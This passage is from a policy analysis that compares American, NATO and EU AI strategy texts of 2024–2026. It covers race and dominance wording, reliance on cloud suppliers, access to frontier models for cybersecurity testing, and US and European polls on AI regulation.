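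| Feature | NSPM-11 (US, 2026) | Action Plan (US, 2025) | AI strategy (NATO, 2024) | Sovereignty package (EU, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names China | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions AGI or superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| Speaks of a race or dominance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requires human accountability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gives allies a role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treats dependence as a risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

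None of the six features separates the two American texts from the EU and NATO texts. The Action Plan matches the EU package on all six, and NSPM-11 matches NATO's strategy on five, but the two American texts match each other on only three. In this small sample, a text's subject predicts its wording better than which side of the Atlantic it comes from. The two texts about armed forces state who is responsible and do not name China, while the two about industry refer to a race and leave accountability to other documents.

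Some of the codes were hard to assign. In NSPM-11 Trump wants "overmatch", a military word for clear superiority. If that counts as dominance, the memorandum has four matches with the Action Plan and four with NATO's strategy. The Commission lists human oversight among the EU's values, but the requirement itself is in the AI Act. NATO wants to help allies "safeguard access to vital components", but does not quite call dependence a risk.

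The size of the difference also depends on which texts are compared. Using Hegseth's Pentagon strategy instead of NSPM-11 would make the American side look much more focused on speed. The Biden administration approved NATO's strategy, so it is not a purely European text. The public versions are also incomplete. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the alliance had released only a summary with few details. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, and the EU package leaves out defence technology. Four texts can show that the contrast in wording has exceptions, but not how common they are.

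Both sides can also answer "yes" to the same question with very different emphasis. The White House opens the Action Plan with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", whereas the Commission wants Europe to rejoin the leaders and "reclaim its place in the global race for geoeconomic power". They mention China for different reasons. The White House wants to contain China's influence, but the Commission mostly cites China for comparison, for example by noting that it accounts for 40 per cent of venture capital funds raised worldwide and the EU for only 5 per cent.

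Larger studies answer somewhat different questions. In *Mainframes*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles over seven years. They found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI shrank. The number of quotations about a race can therefore rise simply because people write more about AI. The study covered articles rather than government documents, and it is six years old.

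The closest published work on the governments themselves is *The summer of AI Action Plans* (Kumar and Chhangani, 2025), which compares the American and European action plans of 2025 and finds broadly similar goals. It also describes American strategy as "reactive and temperamental" because each administration changes it, while the EU reached its position over years of public discussion. If this is right, the American side of a comparison like the one above goes out of date faster.

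### Europeans who talk about a race

Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI race was "far from being over" and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". A month earlier, Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had introduced his government's AI plan by saying that Britain had to "win the global race". Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has a less ambitious goal, as it is meant to secure a stake in frontier AI. NATO officials also talk about a technology race.

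These leaders mainly fear that Europe will be late, and they rarely present China as the opponent. But the Commission shares one premise of the American argument, that an early lead can last. It argues that AI infrastructure has "tipping points", after which a few large platforms stay ahead because they have lower costs and more data. For example, a cloud company with thousands of customers can spread the cost of a new data centre more widely than a small rival, charge less, and win even more customers. The Commission thinks Europe can still reach that size in cloud services and compute, but warns that the opportunity is shrinking as companies sign long contracts and choose sites.

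The Commission shares the race framing's belief that those who move early gain a lasting advantage, but not its belief in a contest with China that one side will win. Hegseth uses the race framing to argue for accepting more risk from imperfect models, while the Commission uses its version to argue for more investment, including a possible public fund that would buy shares in large technology projects. The Commission also wants simpler rules, so both arguments support reducing paperwork.

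European officials are sometimes less frank about whom they are competing with. When the Trump administration criticised the sovereignty package in May 2026, before its release, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied, "It's not about the United States, it's about Europe," according to Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration that future legislative package on tech sovereignty* (2026).

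Regnier's answer was presumably diplomatic, because the package itself makes it hard to believe. The European Commission writes that three American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, and that the EU spends €264 billion a year mostly on American proprietary technology. The package does not single out the United States in law, but Europe can hardly reduce its dependence on foreign cloud services without buying less from American companies. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) describes Europe as trying to depend less on both countries.

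### Two plans for the same models

In the summer of 2026 both sides published plans for dealing with models that are very good at finding software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for deploying frontier models securely. The European Commission followed in July with its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, which GMF reports is meant to improve Europe's ability to evaluate advanced AI systems and to create structured ways to get secure access to them.

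The United States and its European allies have much the same problem. If a new model could find a flaw in the software that controls water pumps in both Ohio and Denmark, officials on both sides would want to know this before criminals did, and would want their own experts to use the model first.

But they get access in different ways. An American agency can ask a domestic company, which has good reason to cooperate with its own government. The Commission has to ask a foreign company, and in June that company's government overruled it. So the word "access" is central to the European plan, whereas American officials mostly worry about who else has access.

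The legal descriptions are also misleading, and a company might well find the American government more forceful than the EU. American policy is officially voluntary, both in the executive order and in the later accord with six companies, while European policy rests on the binding AI Act. Yet ten days after Trump signed his voluntary framework, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off its foreign users within hours. The EU then spent the summer negotiating for permission to test Mythos 5.

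GMF considers the two plans a possible basis for transatlantic talks. It also points to a commitment in the US-EU trade framework to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. Under such agreements, each side usually accepts the other's checks, so manufacturers do not have to pass similar ones twice. GMF would build on that commitment by creating a working group on frontier AI that could settle disputes over export controls early.

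The working group is a sensible idea, since officials in June had no regular forum for raising the matter. But recognising each other's security checks would not give Europeans any right to use an American model, which is what they lost that month.

### Does America innovate while Europe regulates?

GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* calls the popular contrast in its title a stereotype that hides shared priorities. It draws on a December 2025 trip to Paris and Brussels by three American state legislators, a Republican from Utah and Democrats from Virginia and Massachusetts.

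The American legislators had expected Europeans to be interested only in heavy regulation, but many EU officials told them that they supported the Commission's efforts to simplify its rules. The Americans were enthusiastic about new AI laws on both sides of the Atlantic. The two groups agreed most clearly on protecting children and setting "redlines", or uses of AI that should be off limits, such as social scoring or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

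GMF adds that regulation is a poor explanation for Europe's weakness in AI, because many parts of the AI Act had not yet taken effect. It sees fragmented capital markets, high energy costs, the loss of skilled people and a shortage of compute and data as more immediate obstacles. This is mostly convincing, but a law can deter investors before it takes effect, and Europe's rules on personal data have applied since 2018.

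The stereotype that the United States leaves AI unregulated is also wrong. Several states regulate frontier developers, and the White House budget office requires federal agencies to manage the risks of some uses of AI. In NSPM-11, Trump tells officials to keep the rules for national security systems as close to those civilian requirements as is appropriate.

However, three state legislators interested enough in AI to travel to Brussels are not typical of American government, and none has any say over the Pentagon. Military AI was not among the areas of agreement either. The trip is good evidence that Americans and Europeans can agree on consumer protection, but NSPM-11 addresses a different subject.

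### What do the publics want?

Opinion polls suggest that Americans and Europeans differ less than their governments do. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries, along with a separate American sample. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally excited and concerned. About half of Americans were more concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey, although their government talks the most about speed. Italians and Greeks gave similar answers, while the median share who were more concerned across all 25 countries was 34 per cent.

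Pew also asked people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Americans were almost evenly divided about their own, with 44 per cent trusting it and 47 per cent not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

In 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and so had no obvious interest in this result.

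In 2024, the EU's Eurobarometer surveyed about 26,000 Europeans on AI at work, and 84 per cent agreed that it needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. That is close to the American figure, but the European question was easier to agree with because it did not involve giving anything up in return for careful management.

Gallup's two options did not mention China, and more Americans might have chosen speed if they had. All three surveys were mainly about civilian AI, and someone who wants strict rules for chatbots may be happy for the army to move quickly. All three also predate the June 2026 cut-off and that summer's incidents with AI agents. Still, opinion would have to shift a lot to turn 80 to 9 into majority support for speed.

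### Similar words, different policies

Each of the four texts in the table gives allies a different role. In NSPM-11, they may receive American intelligence findings about foreign AI. NATO's allies share test centres and work on common standards. In the Action Plan, they buy American technology. In the EU package, the Commission wants Europeans to build more of that technology themselves, with help from "trusted partners". European governments that followed the Action Plan would buy from the United States many of the things the Commission wants Europe to produce.

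The White House and the Commission also both promote open-source AI, arguing that it frees users from dependence on a single provider. But the White House wants open models "founded on American values" to become global standards, while the Commission wants open source to support European alternatives to American products. If a Belgian ministry adopted an American open-weight model, the White House would count this as a success, but the Commission would be only partly satisfied because Europe would still rely on Americans for the next model.

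Both sides also refer to "responsible use". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises to get the best AI to soldiers and intelligence officers "while ensuring their responsible use", wording that could come from a NATO document. But the phrase covers less in NSPM-11, which omits NATO's requirement that people be able to trace how a program reached its result.

### Different words, similar policies

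The similarities are greatest where governments spend their own money. The Action Plan's main text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for America's AI computing to be "built on American products". The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would encourage public buyers to favour cloud and AI services that add value in Europe. It would also create four levels of "sovereignty assurance" for cloud services, based on criteria such as control of the software, the location of the data centre and staff, and the quality of cybersecurity. Public bodies would have to decide which level each use requires.

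A European city might accept an American cloud service for its library catalogue but require a higher level of sovereignty for its emergency calls. Washington describes its preference for domestic suppliers as a matter of security, and the European Commission describes its own as a matter of sovereignty. A company from the other side of the Atlantic could lose a contract under either policy.

Both governments also worry about relying on too few suppliers. On 3 June 2026, the Commission warned about dependencies that other countries could "weaponise". Two days later, Trump complained in NSPM-11 of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and demanded a supply chain that nobody could cut in wartime. He ordered agencies to buy models from several companies and to plan secure computing centres for national security work. The Commission also wants a wider choice of suppliers, as well as AI gigafactories,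 each with at least the computing power of 75,000 advanced chips.

The practical difference is that American agencies can choose among several leading domestic companies, while the EU must first create some of its alternatives. That takes much longer and depends on money and laws the EU does not yet have. In *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, the British think tank RUSI asks whether the Commission can maintain its resolve. Member governments could still weaken the proposed rules for public buyers, and many of them rely heavily on American software that would be expensive to replace.
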